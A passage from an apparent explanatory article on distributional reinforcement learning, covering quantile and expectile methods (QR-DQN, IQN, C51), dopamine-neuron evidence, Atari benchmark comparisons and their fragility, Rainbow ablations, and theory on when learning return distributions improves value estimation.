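A rare loss can still be missing from every quantile. The lowest of 200 levels is 0.0025, so this may happen to a loss with a probability below one in 400. Suppose an action pays 10 with probability 0.998 and −2,000 with probability 0.002. Its true mean is about 6, but all 200 quantiles equal 10, so the agent would prefer it to a certain payoff of 9. The quantile projection can therefore change the mean, which C51's projection preserves for returns inside its grid.

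### When quantiles cross

A quantile at a higher level can never be lower than one at a lower level, but QR-DQN's loss doesn't force its estimates to keep that order. A single sample can make two estimates cross. Suppose the estimate at level 0.4 is 4.00, the estimate at level 0.6 is 4.05, and β = 0.1. A sample of 4.02 raises the first to 4.04 and lowers the second to 4.01. In a neural network, imperfect fitting can cause larger crossings, especially in states the agent has rarely visited.

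Quantile crossing does not affect an agent that acts on the mean, because the average of the outputs does not depend on their order. It matters when a designer treats an output as a specific quantile, for instance when computing CVaR from the outputs with the lowest levels.

The simplest way to fix crossed quantile estimates is to sort them. If the true quantiles at two levels are 2 and 3 and the estimates are 4 and 1, the absolute errors add up to 4. After sorting, the estimates are 1 and 4 and the errors add up to 2. Sorting can never increase this total, because the true quantiles are in order. A network can also avoid crossings by outputting the lowest quantile and then a series of non-negative gaps, but an error in one gap shifts every quantile above it.

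### Asking for any quantile

QR-DQN can only report the levels that its designer chose. An implicit quantile network, or IQN, takes the level as an input, so the same network can give the quantile at 0.03 or at 0.871. In their 2018 paper on the method, Dabney and colleagues kept most of DQN's architecture. Its first layers turn the screen into a list of features ψ(*x*), and its last layers, *f*, turn the features into one number per action. IQN adds a second list φ(τ), of the same length, that depends on the level, and multiplies the two lists entry by entry:

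$$Z_\tau(x,a)\approx f\big(\psi(x)\odot\phi(\tau)\big)_a,\qquad \phi_j(\tau)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{i=0}^{63}\cos(\pi i\tau)\,w_{ij}+b_j\Big)$$

The network receives the level as 64 cosines of rising frequency. For example, the level 0.5 becomes 1, 0, −1, 0 and so on. The network learns the weights *w* and *b* in training, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero.

At each training step the agent draws *N* random levels τ<sub>i</sub> for the current state and *N′* random levels τ′<sub>j</sub> for the next one. It applies the Huber form of the quantile loss to every pair:

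$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{N'}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N'}\rho^{\kappa}_{\tau_i}\Big(r+\gamma Z_{\tau'_j}(x',a^*)-Z_{\tau_i}(x,a)\Big)$$

In tests on six games, eight levels on each side gave most of the long-run benefit. To choose an action, the agent averages the network's outputs at 32 random levels, which gives a noisy estimate of the mean. If it draws those levels only from between 0 and 0.1, the average estimates CVaR at α = 0.1 instead. Dabney and colleagues used this to run cautious versions of the agent.

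With more levels available, accuracy depends on the size of the network and the amount of training instead of on a fixed *N*. The network can still be wrong about levels it rarely trains on, such as those in the extreme tail, because only one draw in a hundred falls below 0.01. Quantiles can also cross in IQN, because nothing makes the output rise with τ.

Agents that control continuous quantities, such as the forces in a robot's joints, often use a simpler prediction. Distributional Soft Actor-Critic (DSAC), a family of algorithms for such tasks, has a critic that predicts a Gaussian, or bell curve. The critic outputs only a mean and a spread, and is meant partly to curb overestimated values, but it gives every distribution the same shape. The table shows what each method would predict for Risky after ideal training, with the plain quantile loss for QR-DQN and IQN. The correct CVaR is −20.

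| Method | What the designer fixes | What the network predicts | CVaR of Risky at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C51 | 51 returns from −10 to 10 | a probability for each | −10 |
| QR-DQN | 200 levels | a return for each | −20 |
| IQN | how to draw the levels | a return for any level | −20 |
| Gaussian critic (DSAC) | the bell shape | a mean and a spread | about −8.8 |

An action that pays 4 with probability 0.9 and 34 with probability 0.1 also has a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 9, so the Gaussian critic would make the same prediction for it, even though this action never pays less than 4.

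### Pessimists, optimists and expectiles

The quantile update treats errors above and below the estimate differently. The same trick works with ordinary temporal-difference learning, where the size of the step depends on the size of the error δ. The agent simply uses two learning rates:

$$V\leftarrow\begin{cases}V+\beta^{+}\delta & \text{if } \delta>0\\ V+\beta^{-}\delta & \text{if } \delta\le 0\end{cases}$$

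With equal rates, the estimate settles at the mean. If β<sup>−</sup> is larger, bad surprises move the estimate more than good ones of the same size, so it settles below the mean.

Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, built cautious agents on this principle. They multiplied positive errors by 1 − *c* and negative errors by 1 + *c*, with *c* between −1 and 1. At *c* = 0.8, a negative error counts nine times as much as a positive error of the same size. The estimate for Risky then settles at −5, so the agent chooses Safe. The agent stores only one number per action, and its designer fixes its attitude to risk before training.

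A population of estimates with many different ratios between the two rates holds much more information, because its members settle at different points across the distribution. Those points are expectiles. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, defines the expectile *e* at level τ as the solution of

$$\tau\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Z-e)^{+}\big]=(1-\tau)\,\mathbb{E}\big[(e-Z)^{+}\big],\qquad \tau=\frac{\beta^{+}}{\beta^{+}+\beta^{-}}$$

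An expectile balances the average distance to the returns above it against the average distance to those below, while a quantile balances only how often returns fall on each side. At 0.5, the expectile is the mean and the quantile is the median. For the uniform return between 0 and 10, the expectile at 0.1 is 2.5 and the quantile is 1.

Expectiles therefore change with the size of a rare loss, which may leave a single quantile unchanged. Risky's expectile at 0.2 falls from about 0.8 to about −608 when the bad outcome worsens from −20 to −2,000.

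The drawback of expectiles is that they are harder to learn from. An agent can use a set of quantiles directly as possible returns, but it can't do this with expectiles. If an action returns 0 or 10 with equal probability, its expectiles at 0.25 and 0.75 are 2.5 and 7.5, so an agent that treated them as the possible returns would halve the spread. It must first find a distribution that fits the expectiles, then draw samples from it. Each member of the population learns from these samples, while Mihatsch and Neuneier's agent learns from its own pessimistic prediction for the next state, so its caution builds up from step to step.

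### Evidence from the brain

Neuroscientists have long interpreted the activity of certain dopamine neurons as a prediction error. The neurons fire faster when a reward exceeds the prediction and slower when it falls short. In the standard theory, all of them measure the error from the same prediction, the mean. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues proposed in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (2020) that neurons differ in how heavily they weight good surprises relative to bad ones, and so come to measure errors from different predictions. Because each neuron's response is roughly proportional to the error on either side of its prediction, the researchers modelled the predictions as expectiles.

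Dabney and colleagues tested this on recordings from mice that received one of seven amounts of water at random, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. For each of 40 dopamine neurons, they estimated the amount at which the response switched from a decrease to an increase. The lowest of these reversal points fell between the two smallest amounts, and the highest fell between the two largest. Five microlitres pushed 13 neurons significantly above their normal firing rate and 10 below it. Reversal points estimated from half of the data predicted those from the other half, so the variety was not just noise. Neurons that weighted good surprises more also had higher reversal points, as the theory requires. When they interpreted the responses as expectiles, they recovered a distribution with several of the true peaks.

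Lowet, Zheng and colleagues studied the striatum, the main target of these dopamine neurons, in *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning* (2024 preprint; revised version published in *Nature* in 2025). Mice learned that some odours predicted 4 microlitres of water and others predicted an equal chance of 2 or 6. They licked equally in anticipation of both, but their striatal activity differed. Each reward was paired with two odours, so the difference wasn't simply a response to smell. Destroying dopamine inputs on one side of the brain weakened this difference but left the coding of the mean intact. Two classes of striatal neuron, D1 and D2, preferentially encoded the upper and lower tails of the reward distribution respectively. The results support a code for spread that depends on dopamine, but they don't single out expectiles, since a quantile version of the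 model fitted about as well. Because the mice licked equally for both rewards, the experiment also doesn't show that they use the information to make choices.

Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025) also studied reward timing in *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*. The study's supplement lists 43 identified dopamine neurons from six mice. According to the Champalimaud Foundation (2025), where the team works, the neurons jointly encode a map of possible rewards across amount and delay.

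Varied responses have other possible explanations. Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons* that signals about reward and behaviour differ between groups of dopamine neurons, so some of the variety may reflect different functions instead of different degrees of optimism. Variety in the striatum can also arise without varied dopamine signals. *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns* includes a model in which D1 and D2 neurons learn different values from one shared error because they weight its positive and negative parts differently. Lowet and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers reject the idea that dopamine neurons carry a probabilistic code.

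## How much does learning the distribution improve performance?

The best-known evidence comes from Atari games, where agents that learned return distributions scored far higher in 2017 and 2018 than DQN, which learned only averages. All of these agents still chose the action with the highest average return. Later tests found a smaller gain or none, depending on the rest of the agent and the length of training. Several strong agents for simulated robots now use distributional critics, but they combine them with other changes, so the critic's own contribution is hard to measure.

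### The Atari scores

The benchmark consists of 57 games for the Atari 2600 console. Bellemare and colleagues tuned C51 on five of them and kept the other 52 for testing. An agent trains on each game for 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play at 60 frames a second. Every million frames the researchers test the agent, and at the end they report its best result. They then convert the points into a percentage of a human baseline:

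$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{agent}-\text{random}}{\text{human}-\text{random}}$$

Random play scores 0% and the human reference player scores 100%. In Breakout, random play earns 1.7 points and the human earns 30.5, so DQN's 385.5 points give it a score of 1,333%.

In their paper on IQN, Dabney and colleagues compared the main agents:

| Agent | Mean | Median | Shortfall from human level | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
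| DQN | 228% | 79% | 0.334 | 1 |
| C51 | 701% | 178% | 0.152 | 1 |
| QR-DQN | 864% | 193% | 0.165 | 3 |
| IQN | 1,019% | 218% | 0.141 | 5 |
| Rainbow | 1,189% | 230% | 0.144 | 2 |

The shortfall is an average over games, where a game at or above the human score counts as 0 and a game at the level of random play counts as 1. The last column gives the number of independent training runs used for each figure. DQN and C51 have only one run each, so the table can't show how much their scores would vary between runs.

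C51 (Bellemare and colleagues) and QR-DQN (Dabney and colleagues) come closest to isolating the effect of learning the distribution, because they use DQN's network with only its output changed. But they also use a different loss and a different optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights, so their lead over DQN may not come from the distribution alone. IQN learns quantiles at random levels instead of fixed ones and otherwise uses the same settings as QR-DQN, so its lead over QR-DQN is better evidence that this change improves performance.

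Rainbow combines C51 with five other improvements to DQN. Prioritised replay trains more often on informative past steps. Multi-step learning adds up several real rewards before relying on a prediction. Double DQN reduces overestimation. The other two are a "dueling" network design and noise in the network's weights that encourages exploration. An agent that used prioritised replay and the dueling design, but didn't learn a distribution, had a median score of 172%, only 6 percentage points below C51's.

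In the IQN paper, Dabney and colleagues tested a version of the method with a single random quantile level on each side of the update, which leaves it with as many loss terms as DQN. They had thought its performance might fall to about DQN's, but on six games it still scored roughly three times as much as DQN late in training.

### How fragile the averages are

Bellemare and colleagues first reported a mean of 1,010% for C51 and later corrected it to 701%. The error came from one game, Atlantis, in which some test episodes had run past the usual limit of 30 minutes. The human reference player beats random play by only about 16,000 points in Atlantis, so a long episode can produce a very high percentage. Enforcing the limit reduced C51's Atlantis score from 22,824% to 5,199%, which lowered the mean over 57 games by 309 percentage points. The median stayed at 178%.

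IQN's lead over QR-DQN has a similar weakness. The IQN paper reports scores from a single run of each agent, and in James Bond IQN scored 35,108 while QR-DQN scored 4,703. The human score was about 303, so the normalized scores are roughly 12,800% and 1,700%. That difference alone adds 195 percentage points to the gap between the agents' means over 57 games, and the means in the table are only 155 points apart. A single game can therefore decide such a comparison, although James Bond may matter less in the table, which averages over several runs.

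The median resists outliers, but it varies between reports. The original QR-DQN paper reported a mean of 915% and a median of 211%, while the IQN paper reported 864% and 193% for the same algorithm. The 18-point gap between those medians is larger than QR-DQN's 15-point lead over C51 in the table. The Rainbow paper reported a median of 164% for a rerun of C51.

Counting the games in which one agent beats another avoids the problem of huge percentages. C51 beat DQN in 50 of the 57 games, and QR-DQN beat DQN in 54. In a separate comparison averaged over three runs, C51 had overtaken a fully trained DQN in 45 games after 50 million frames. An advantage in so many games is unlikely to come from one lucky run or one unusual score.

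C51's advantage in a typical game was much smaller than its average advantage. Bellemare and colleagues also tested C51 on a version of the benchmark that rejects the agent's chosen action a quarter of the time, so that an agent can't succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. They rescaled the scores so that random play counted as 0% and DQN as 100%. C51's improvement over DQN averaged 126%, but the median improvement was 21.5%.

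The ranking also depends on which games count most. C51 has a smaller shortfall from human level than QR-DQN, despite its lower mean and median. IQN has a slightly smaller shortfall than Rainbow, and Dabney and colleagues note that Rainbow's remaining lead comes entirely from games in which both agents already beat the human. When episodes begin from positions reached by human players, the median scores are 162% for IQN, 153% for Rainbow, 125% for C51 and 68% for DQN. Results in games with rare rewards were mixed. Bellemare and colleagues point to C51's good performance in Venture and Private Eye, and IQN scored 1,318 in Venture against DQN's 163. But DQN, QR-DQN and IQN all scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where the human scored 4,753.

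### Removing the distribution from Rainbow

In *Rainbow*, Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017) removed each of the agent's six components in turn to measure what it contributed, a method called ablation. Prioritised replay and multi-step learning mattered most, and the full agent beat the versions without them in 53 of the 57 games. Distributional learning came third. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024), which describes a newer agent that runs on a desktop PC, also ranks it third by impact.

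For the first 40 million frames, Rainbow performed just as well without learning the distribution. After that, the version that didn't learn it fell behind, mainly in games where the agent was near or above human level.

This delay matters to anyone with limited compute. *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (2021) repeats the ablation with only 10 million frames and reports that removing distributional learning had no significant effect on learning speed or final performance. Replacing C51 with QR-DQN made no clear difference either. The paper's final agent leaves out distributional learning because it would have added a lot of complexity for a negligible gain.

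Rainbow gained nothing early in training from learning the distribution, but QR-DQN, a simpler agent, had a large early lead over DQN. On the six games in the IQN experiments, QR-DQN averaged 144% of the human baseline over its first 10 million frames, while DQN averaged 32%. Prioritised replay and multi-step learning may already speed up Rainbow's early training and leave little for the distribution to add. QR-DQN also uses a different optimiser from DQN, which may account for part of its lead.

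The answer may differ on other tasks. Obando-Ceron and Castro re-examined Rainbow in *Revisiting Rainbow* (2020) and, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), argued that smaller benchmarks can reveal different interactions between its components. Smaller benchmarks also let more researchers run ablations. Training one version of Rainbow once on all 57 games takes about six years' worth of play, and an ablation study needs a version for every component.

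### Distributional critics in current agents

Much of the recent work concerns continuous control, for example of robot joints. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* and Palenicek and colleagues describe four agents with distributional critics. At least three of them (SimbaV2, BRC and XQC) use the categorical kind. Each also changes something else:

| Agent | What it combines with a distributional critic |
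|---|---|
| SimbaV2 | scaling of the network's features and weights to a fixed length |
| BRC | a very large critic network with layer normalisation, and the average of two critics |
| XQC | batch normalisation and weight normalisation |
| FastTD3 | many simulations in parallel and large training batches |

Normalisation keeps the numbers inside a network on a stable scale, which makes large networks easier to train. Palenicek and colleagues report that XQC matched or outperformed agents that relied on several critics and more frequent updates, but they credit the combination of two kinds of normalisation and a categorical critic. The experiments with low-rank adaptation don't separate the effects of these parts either, because they change how the critic's inner layers learn and leave the categorical output of SimbaV2 and BRC as it was.

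The success of these agents therefore shows that agents with categorical critics can perform well, but not how well the same agents would do with an ordinary critic.

### A controlled comparison from 2026

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?*, changed the critic while keeping the rest of the agent the same. In residual reinforcement learning, the agent starts with a policy that has already learned a task by imitation. That policy stays fixed, and the agent learns only a small correction to it:

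$$a=a_{\text{base}}+\lambda\,a_{\text{res}}$$

Here *a*<sub>base</sub> is the original policy's action, *a*<sub>res</sub> is the correction, and λ, typically 0.1, limits the correction's size. The critic receives only the combined action, so it has to detect the effect of a small change to a much larger number.

Ma and colleagues had expected a distribution might help the critic do this. They compared an ordinary squared-error critic with three distributional ones: C51, quantile regression, and TQC, a quantile method that discards the highest estimates to avoid overestimating returns. All four used Soft Actor-Critic on simulated manipulation tasks, had layer normalisation, and began with 20,000 steps of experience from the original policy.

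With this set-up, the agents eventually reached nearly perfect success rates, so the critics were compared on how fast the agents learned. On two of the harder tasks, with eight training runs for each critic, the critic trained with squared error did as well as the distributional critics or better.

This is stronger evidence about the critic than the success of SimbaV2 or XQC, because the other components stayed the same. But the evidence is narrow, since it comes from only two tasks, in which the agent makes only small corrections to an already competent policy. Ma and colleagues themselves note that distributional critics have proved useful in larger systems and in agents that learn many tasks at once.

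Their explanation for the result is less convincing than the result itself. They sampled 1,024 state-action pairs in a task where a robot inserts a peg into a hole. The correction shifted the average predicted value by 0.27, and they argue that squared error suffices because the effect is a change in the mean. But the distribution they plotted shows how predicted values vary across the pairs, not how the return from any single pair varies.

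In the same experiments, layer normalisation alone substantially sped up learning with a squared-error critic and roughly doubled the critic's sensitivity to the correction. Combined with the initial experience from the original policy, it brought the agent to 90% success on the peg task about six times faster than Policy Decorator, the leading earlier method for residual learning. The current agents SimbaV2, BRC and XQC all use some form of normalisation too, so it may explain part of the performance credited to their categorical critics.

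## In theory, when can it help an agent that acts only on the mean?

C51, QR-DQN and IQN choose actions using only the mean of each distribution they have learned. DQN learns the means directly and chooses in the same way, so its much lower scores on Atari are puzzling. In simple settings, a categorical method predicts exactly the same means as ordinary learning and gains nothing. Other ways of learning a distribution can estimate the mean better, but only under particular conditions.

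### The reasons offered in 2017

C51's inventors were surprised by the improvement themselves, and suggested five possible reasons:

- An agent with imperfect estimates can keep switching between policies, which researchers call chattering. Small gradient steps on distributions may average over the alternatives and soften the effect.
- When outcomes look random because the agent can't tell two states apart, a distribution that includes every outcome may be a more stable target.
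- The probability of each return is an extra prediction, and a network that learns many related predictions may develop more useful features.
- The designer can build in assumptions. C51's grid, for example, treats all returns above 10 as equal. Similar clipping made DQN significantly worse.
- Cross-entropy between categorical distributions is fairly easy to minimise.

They argued that learning distributions helps when the agent has to approximate. A neural network approximates because it can't store a separate prediction for every possible screen. A table stores one for every state and action, so if they were right, an agent that uses a table shouldn't benefit.

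### Two learners with the same experience

Lyle, Castro and Bellemare (2019), in *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether learning a distribution changes the means, using a method called coupled updates. One learner stores an expected return for each state and action, and the other stores a distribution of returns. They start with equal means and receive the same states, actions and rewards. Each then applies its own version of the same update. If the means still agree after every update, whatever the experience, then learning the distribution makes no difference to an agent that acts only on the mean.

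Suppose the distribution learner gives 0 and 10 a probability of one half each, and the ordinary learner predicts the same mean, 5. The next target is 6, and the step size is 0.1. The ordinary learner moves to 5 + 0.1 × (6 − 5) = 5.1. The distribution learner multiplies its old probabilities by 0.9 and puts the remaining 0.1 on 6. This leaves 0.45 on 0, 0.45 on 10 and 0.1 on 6, so its mean is also 4.5 + 0.6 = 5.1.

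A grid doesn't change this, because C51's projection preserves the mean of any target inside the grid. With atoms at 0, 5 and 10, the updated probabilities are 0.45, 0.08 and 0.47, and the mean is again 5.1.

The means agree because the mean of a mixture is the same mixture of the means:

$$\mathbb{E}[Z_{\text{new}}]=(1-\beta)\,\mathbb{E}[Z_{\text{old}}]+\beta\,\big(r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[Z(x',a')]\big)$$

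This is the ordinary update. If the means are equal before a step, they are equal after it, so they stay equal. Two agents that choose actions by the mean and explore using the same random numbers would then take the same actions and collect the same experience.

This rules out several explanations, at least in tables with a grid wide enough for every return. Learning the distribution can't reduce the variance of the estimated means, because both learners produce the same estimates. It also can't reduce chattering or help to find the best action, because the sequence of greedy policies is the same. The result doesn't depend on where the samples come from, so learning the distribution wouldn't help a table that lumped two different states together, however random the outcomes looked.

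### Where the equivalence breaks

The equivalence depends on the exact form of the update. Lyle and colleagues show that it also holds for gradient steps on the Cramér distance if the grid is evenly spaced and the learner adjusts cumulative probabilities, but fails if the learner adjusts the probabilities of individual atoms. In their example, the atoms are 0, 1 and 2, the prediction gives each a probability of one third, and the target gives one half to 0 and one half to 2. Both means are 1, so an ordinary learner would not change its estimate. A gradient step of size 0.3 lowers the middle probability from 0.33 to 0.23 and leaves the others alone. The probabilities then add up to 0.9, and the calculated mean also falls to 0.9.

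On a 12-by-12 grid world, the cumulative version performed identically to ordinary Q-learning when both used the same random seed. The version that adjusted individual probabilities did better on some seeds and worse on others. On a three-state chain, the latter version chose poor routes more often as training went on, and some of its "probabilities" became negative.

C51's softmax also breaks the equivalence, even when predictions are stored in a table. Suppose the atoms are at 0, 5 and 10, with predicted probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 and target probabilities of 0.25, 0.75 and 0. Both distributions have a mean of 3.75, so a learner that tracks only the mean would stay there. But one cross-entropy step of size 0.1 on the softmax inputs raises C51's predicted mean to about 3.77, which is not necessarily an improvement.

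### Linear features and deep networks

Linear methods lie between tables and neural networks. They describe each state and action by a fixed list of numbers, called features, and predict with a weighted sum of them. This is a form of approximation because all states share the weights. The equivalence still holds if the weighted sums give cumulative probabilities on an evenly spaced grid and the total probability stays at 1, so approximation alone is not enough to produce a benefit.

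Lyle and colleagues then tested simplified versions of DQN, C51 and S51 on two small control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) and swinging up a two-jointed pendulum (Acrobot). S51 drops C51's softmax and trains on the Cramér distance. With linear features, DQN learned faster than both distributional methods, and reducing the number of features hurt those methods more than it hurt DQN. In theory, S51 should have matched DQN, and the researchers attribute the gap to initial predictions that didn't add up to 1.

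The ranking changed when Lyle and colleagues replaced the fixed features with a two-layer neural network that learned its own. C51 now generally beat DQN, although both eventually reached the same level. S51 performed poorly, and on Acrobot it did far worse than C51. Lyle and colleagues concluded that the benefit comes mainly from better learning in the early layers of the network and from the softmax. Two small tasks are weak evidence for that, but the result fits the theory, because the equivalence doesn't cover either of these.

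Bellemare, Le Roux and colleagues introduced S51 in *Distributional reinforcement learning with linear function approximation* (2019) because C51's combination of projection and cross-entropy makes convergence hard to prove. S51 uses the Cramér distance for both the projection and the loss. It lets the network output any numbers, including negative ones, but penalizes outputs that don't sum to 1. They proved that, for a fixed policy and linear features, a version of this method converges to a single set of predictions, which it might not do without the penalty.

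Their guarantee for the mean is weaker than the one for ordinary temporal-difference learning. Both bounds multiply the smallest error the features allow by a factor that grows with γ. At γ = 0.99, this factor is 10 for the distributional method and about 7 for the ordinary one. The distributional bound on the squared error can also include a constant factor equal to the number of atoms, which is 51 for a grid like C51's. The corresponding constant for the ordinary method is 1.

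A looser bound doesn't prove a larger error, though. Bellemare and colleagues call their bound slightly misleading because it assumes that the grid gets wider as atoms are added. And where the predictions sum to 1, the equivalence result shows that the mean is the same as in ordinary learning. They still think it's reasonable to expect inadequate features to do more harm to a method that models more things, and the CartPole results with few features are consistent with that.

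With a deep network on five Atari games, S51 scored higher than DQN and did as well as C51 on three of them. So negative "probabilities" don't necessarily stop an agent from performing well, and S51's poor result on Acrobot does not generalise to Atari.

### Quantiles as an estimate of the mean

Lyle and colleagues left out quantile methods, whose updates are not mixtures. If the earlier prediction, split between 0 and 10, is treated as quantile estimates at levels 0.25 and 0.75, a target of 6 with β = 0.1 raises the lower estimate by 0.025 and lowers the upper one by the same amount. The mean therefore stays at 5, where ordinary learning gives 5.1. If the target were 6,000, the quantile mean would rise only to 5.05, while the ordinary estimate would rise to 604.5.

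This resistance to extreme samples can make quantile learning the better way to estimate a mean. Rowland, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation*, compared the two methods in tables, with a fixed policy. Ordinary learning converges to the true mean under standard conditions, but a rare, very large reward can push its estimate a long way off. A quantile update has a maximum size, so the learner can use larger steps without large errors. The price is a bias that remains after training, because the average of a limited number of quantiles is not exactly the mean. If all rewards lie between *R*<sub>min</sub> and *R*<sub>max</sub>, the bias with *m* quantiles is at most

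$$\frac{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}{2m\,(1-\gamma)^2}$$

For rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and 128 quantiles, that is about 0.4, where returns can range from 0 to 10.

Rowland and colleagues tested both methods on nine small environments, which combined three kinds of transition with three kinds of reward. They ran each method 1,000 times at many step sizes and measured the error in the estimated means. With 128 quantiles, quantile learning was more accurate in every environment with random transitions, even when the rewards were fixed. Its advantage was substantial when rewards had infinite variance. In the fully deterministic environment, ordinary learning was far better, because each target is exact and the learner can move all the way to it. Sixteen quantiles did about as well as 128, but a single quantile was less accurate than ordinary learning in several environments.

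The limit on step size doesn't explain the whole gain. The researchers also built a variant that used the same kind of update but took only the mean at the next state as its target, so it learned the randomness of one step instead of the whole return. It generally did worse than full quantile learning, and in several random environments it did worse than ordinary learning too. Near convergence, its updates often had several times the variance of those in full quantile learning, which smooths out some of the noise by averaging each update over all the predicted returns for the next state.

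These experiments measured predictions, not the quality of an agent's choices. They also don't easily explain QR-DQN's success on Atari, because the games are deterministic. Hidden information and a changing policy do make outcomes look random to an Atari agent, but the experiments don't show whether this apparent randomness is enough to explain QR-DQN's success.

### Less data when costs are small or steady

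Other theoretical work studies how much data an agent needs to find a good policy. It usually uses costs instead of rewards and scales the total cost of an episode to lie between 0 and 1. Under a standard guarantee, the learned policy's cost after *n* samples exceeds the best policy's by at most about 1/√*n*, so halving this excess takes four times as much data.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Being Distributional*, proved a better guarantee for agents that learn distributions by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the candidate that makes the observed data most probable. Ignoring constants and the complexity of the problem, the excess cost is at most about

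$$\sqrt{\frac{V^*}{n}}+\frac{1}{n}$$

where *V*\* is the expected cost of the best policy. With 10,000 samples and *V*\* = 0.01, this is 0.0011, compared with 0.01 for the standard guarantee. Researchers call such results small-loss bounds. The paper also covers learning from a fixed dataset, where the agent can compete with any policy that the data cover well or that has a low cost.

A small-loss bound doesn't help when even the best policy has a high expected cost. If the best action always has a cost of 0.5, *V*\* is 0.5 and the guarantee is hardly better than the standard one, even though nothing in the task is random. *More Benefits of Being Distributional* (Wang, Oertell and colleagues, 2024) gives a bound that depends on the variance of the return instead of the expected cost. In this example the variance is zero, so only the 1/*n* term remains. Such second-order bounds also imply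 small-loss bounds, apart from constants, because the variance of a cost between 0 and 1 can't exceed its mean.

The proof rests on an inequality about two distributions *p* and *q* on the interval from 0 to 1. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2024), in *The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning*, state it as

$$|\bar p-\bar q|\le 6\,\sigma(p)\,h(p,q)+8\,h(p,q)^2$$

Here the bars denote means, σ is the standard deviation, and *h* is the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities. Maximum likelihood reduces *h*² at a rate of about 1/*n*. When *h* is 0.01, the means may still differ by about 0.03 if σ(*p*) = 0.5, but by at most 0.0008 if σ(*p*) = 0.

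The steady action that always costs 0.5 also shows why squared error can waste data. A wrong model might predict that it always costs 0.52. One observation of 0.5 has zero probability under that model, so maximum likelihood rules it out. The model's squared error is only 0.0004 per observation, which noise from more erratic actions can easily hide.

The 2024 survey compares three losses in a one-step problem, where the agent sees a situation, chooses once and pays a cost:

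| Loss | What the agent learns | Worst case | Small optimal cost | Small variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | the mean | 1/√*n* | 1/√*n* | 1/√*n* |
| Binary cross-entropy | the mean | 1/√*n* | 1/*n* | 1/√*n* |
| Likelihood | the distribution | 1/√*n* | 1/*n* | 1/*n* |

Binary cross-entropy treats the predicted mean as a probability. It achieves the small-cost rate without learning a distribution, so the 2023 result doesn't show that an agent needs one. Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues (2025) also report in *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* that cross-entropy losses can outperform squared error in linear reinforcement learning. Only the small-variance rate distinguishes learning a distribution from learning a mean with a better loss.

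The likelihood guarantees require stronger assumptions. The agent's set of candidate distributions must include the true one, whereas the other two losses need only the true mean. In tasks with many steps, the Bellman update of any candidate must also be a candidate. To explore, the algorithm keeps every candidate whose likelihood is close to the best and acts on the most optimistic one, a search that is computationally intractable in general. For episodes of 10 steps, one term of the 2023 bound on total excess cost exceeds 1.8 million. Since no episode can cost more than 1, the bound is uninformative until the agent has played more episodes than that. The bound therefore describes how learning speeds up but does not estimate how much data a real agent would need.

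The 2023 paper tested a practical algorithm for one-step problems on three tasks built from real datasets (house prices, insurance risk and images). The algorithm had lower average costs than a method based on squared error. It also beat a method based on binary cross-entropy, which has the same kind of small-loss guarantee. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that existing theory can't fully explain the advantage over binary cross-entropy.

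### Why these results do not contradict the equivalence

The equivalence applies to a particular pair of updates, and the methods that outperform ordinary learning use different ones. A quantile update does not depend on the size of an error, so the mean of the learned distribution follows a different path from the ordinary value estimate, even when both are stored in a table.

The likelihood results depend on how observations constrain a shared set of candidates. If a one-step agent kept a separate, unrestricted distribution for every situation and action, maximum likelihood would reproduce the observed frequencies. The mean of that distribution is the sample average, which also minimises squared error. Any advantage would then have to come from exploration, because the likelihood also determines which candidates the agent still considers possible.

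Quantile learning helps when outcomes are noisy, and likelihood helps when they are steady. These seemingly opposite results come from different settings. Rowland and colleagues compared estimates stored in tables, where ordinary learning is already nearly exact if nothing is random. Wang and colleagues compared guarantees for models that share what they learn across situations, so noise in one situation can worsen predictions in another.

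Neither the equivalence guarantee nor the likelihood guarantee applies to C51's Atari agent. Its softmax breaks the equivalence, and the agent explores by taking occasional random actions instead of searching a set of plausible distributions, as the likelihood guarantee requires, so neither result can establish why it beat DQN.

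## In deep networks, does the gain come from the distribution or from the loss function?

C51 changed DQN in two ways. Its network learned a return distribution instead of an average, and it was trained with a classification loss instead of a regression loss. Either change could explain C51's higher scores.

Two of the reasons that C51's inventors suggested correspond to these changes. The first is that the extra predictions (auxiliary tasks) help the network learn better features. The second is that cross-entropy is easier to minimise than the squared error of a single number. If so, the bins don't need to represent possible returns.

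### One quantile per update

Dabney and colleagues used IQN to test whether the benefit comes from the extra predictions working as auxiliary tasks. IQN draws *N* random quantile levels for the current state and *N′* for the next one, so they reasoned that under this explanation the benefit should vanish at *N* = 1. They tried values of 1, 8, 32 and 64 for both *N* and *N′* on six Atari games, and averaged the scores over the first 10 million and the last 10 million of 200 million frames.

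Early scores kept rising as *N* increased. *N′* also had a strong effect on early scores, but raising it past 8 had almost no effect on late ones, although the researchers had expected it to matter most late in training. Late in training, the single-sample agent scored roughly 760% of the human baseline, compared with 253% for DQN and 1,243% for QR-DQN.

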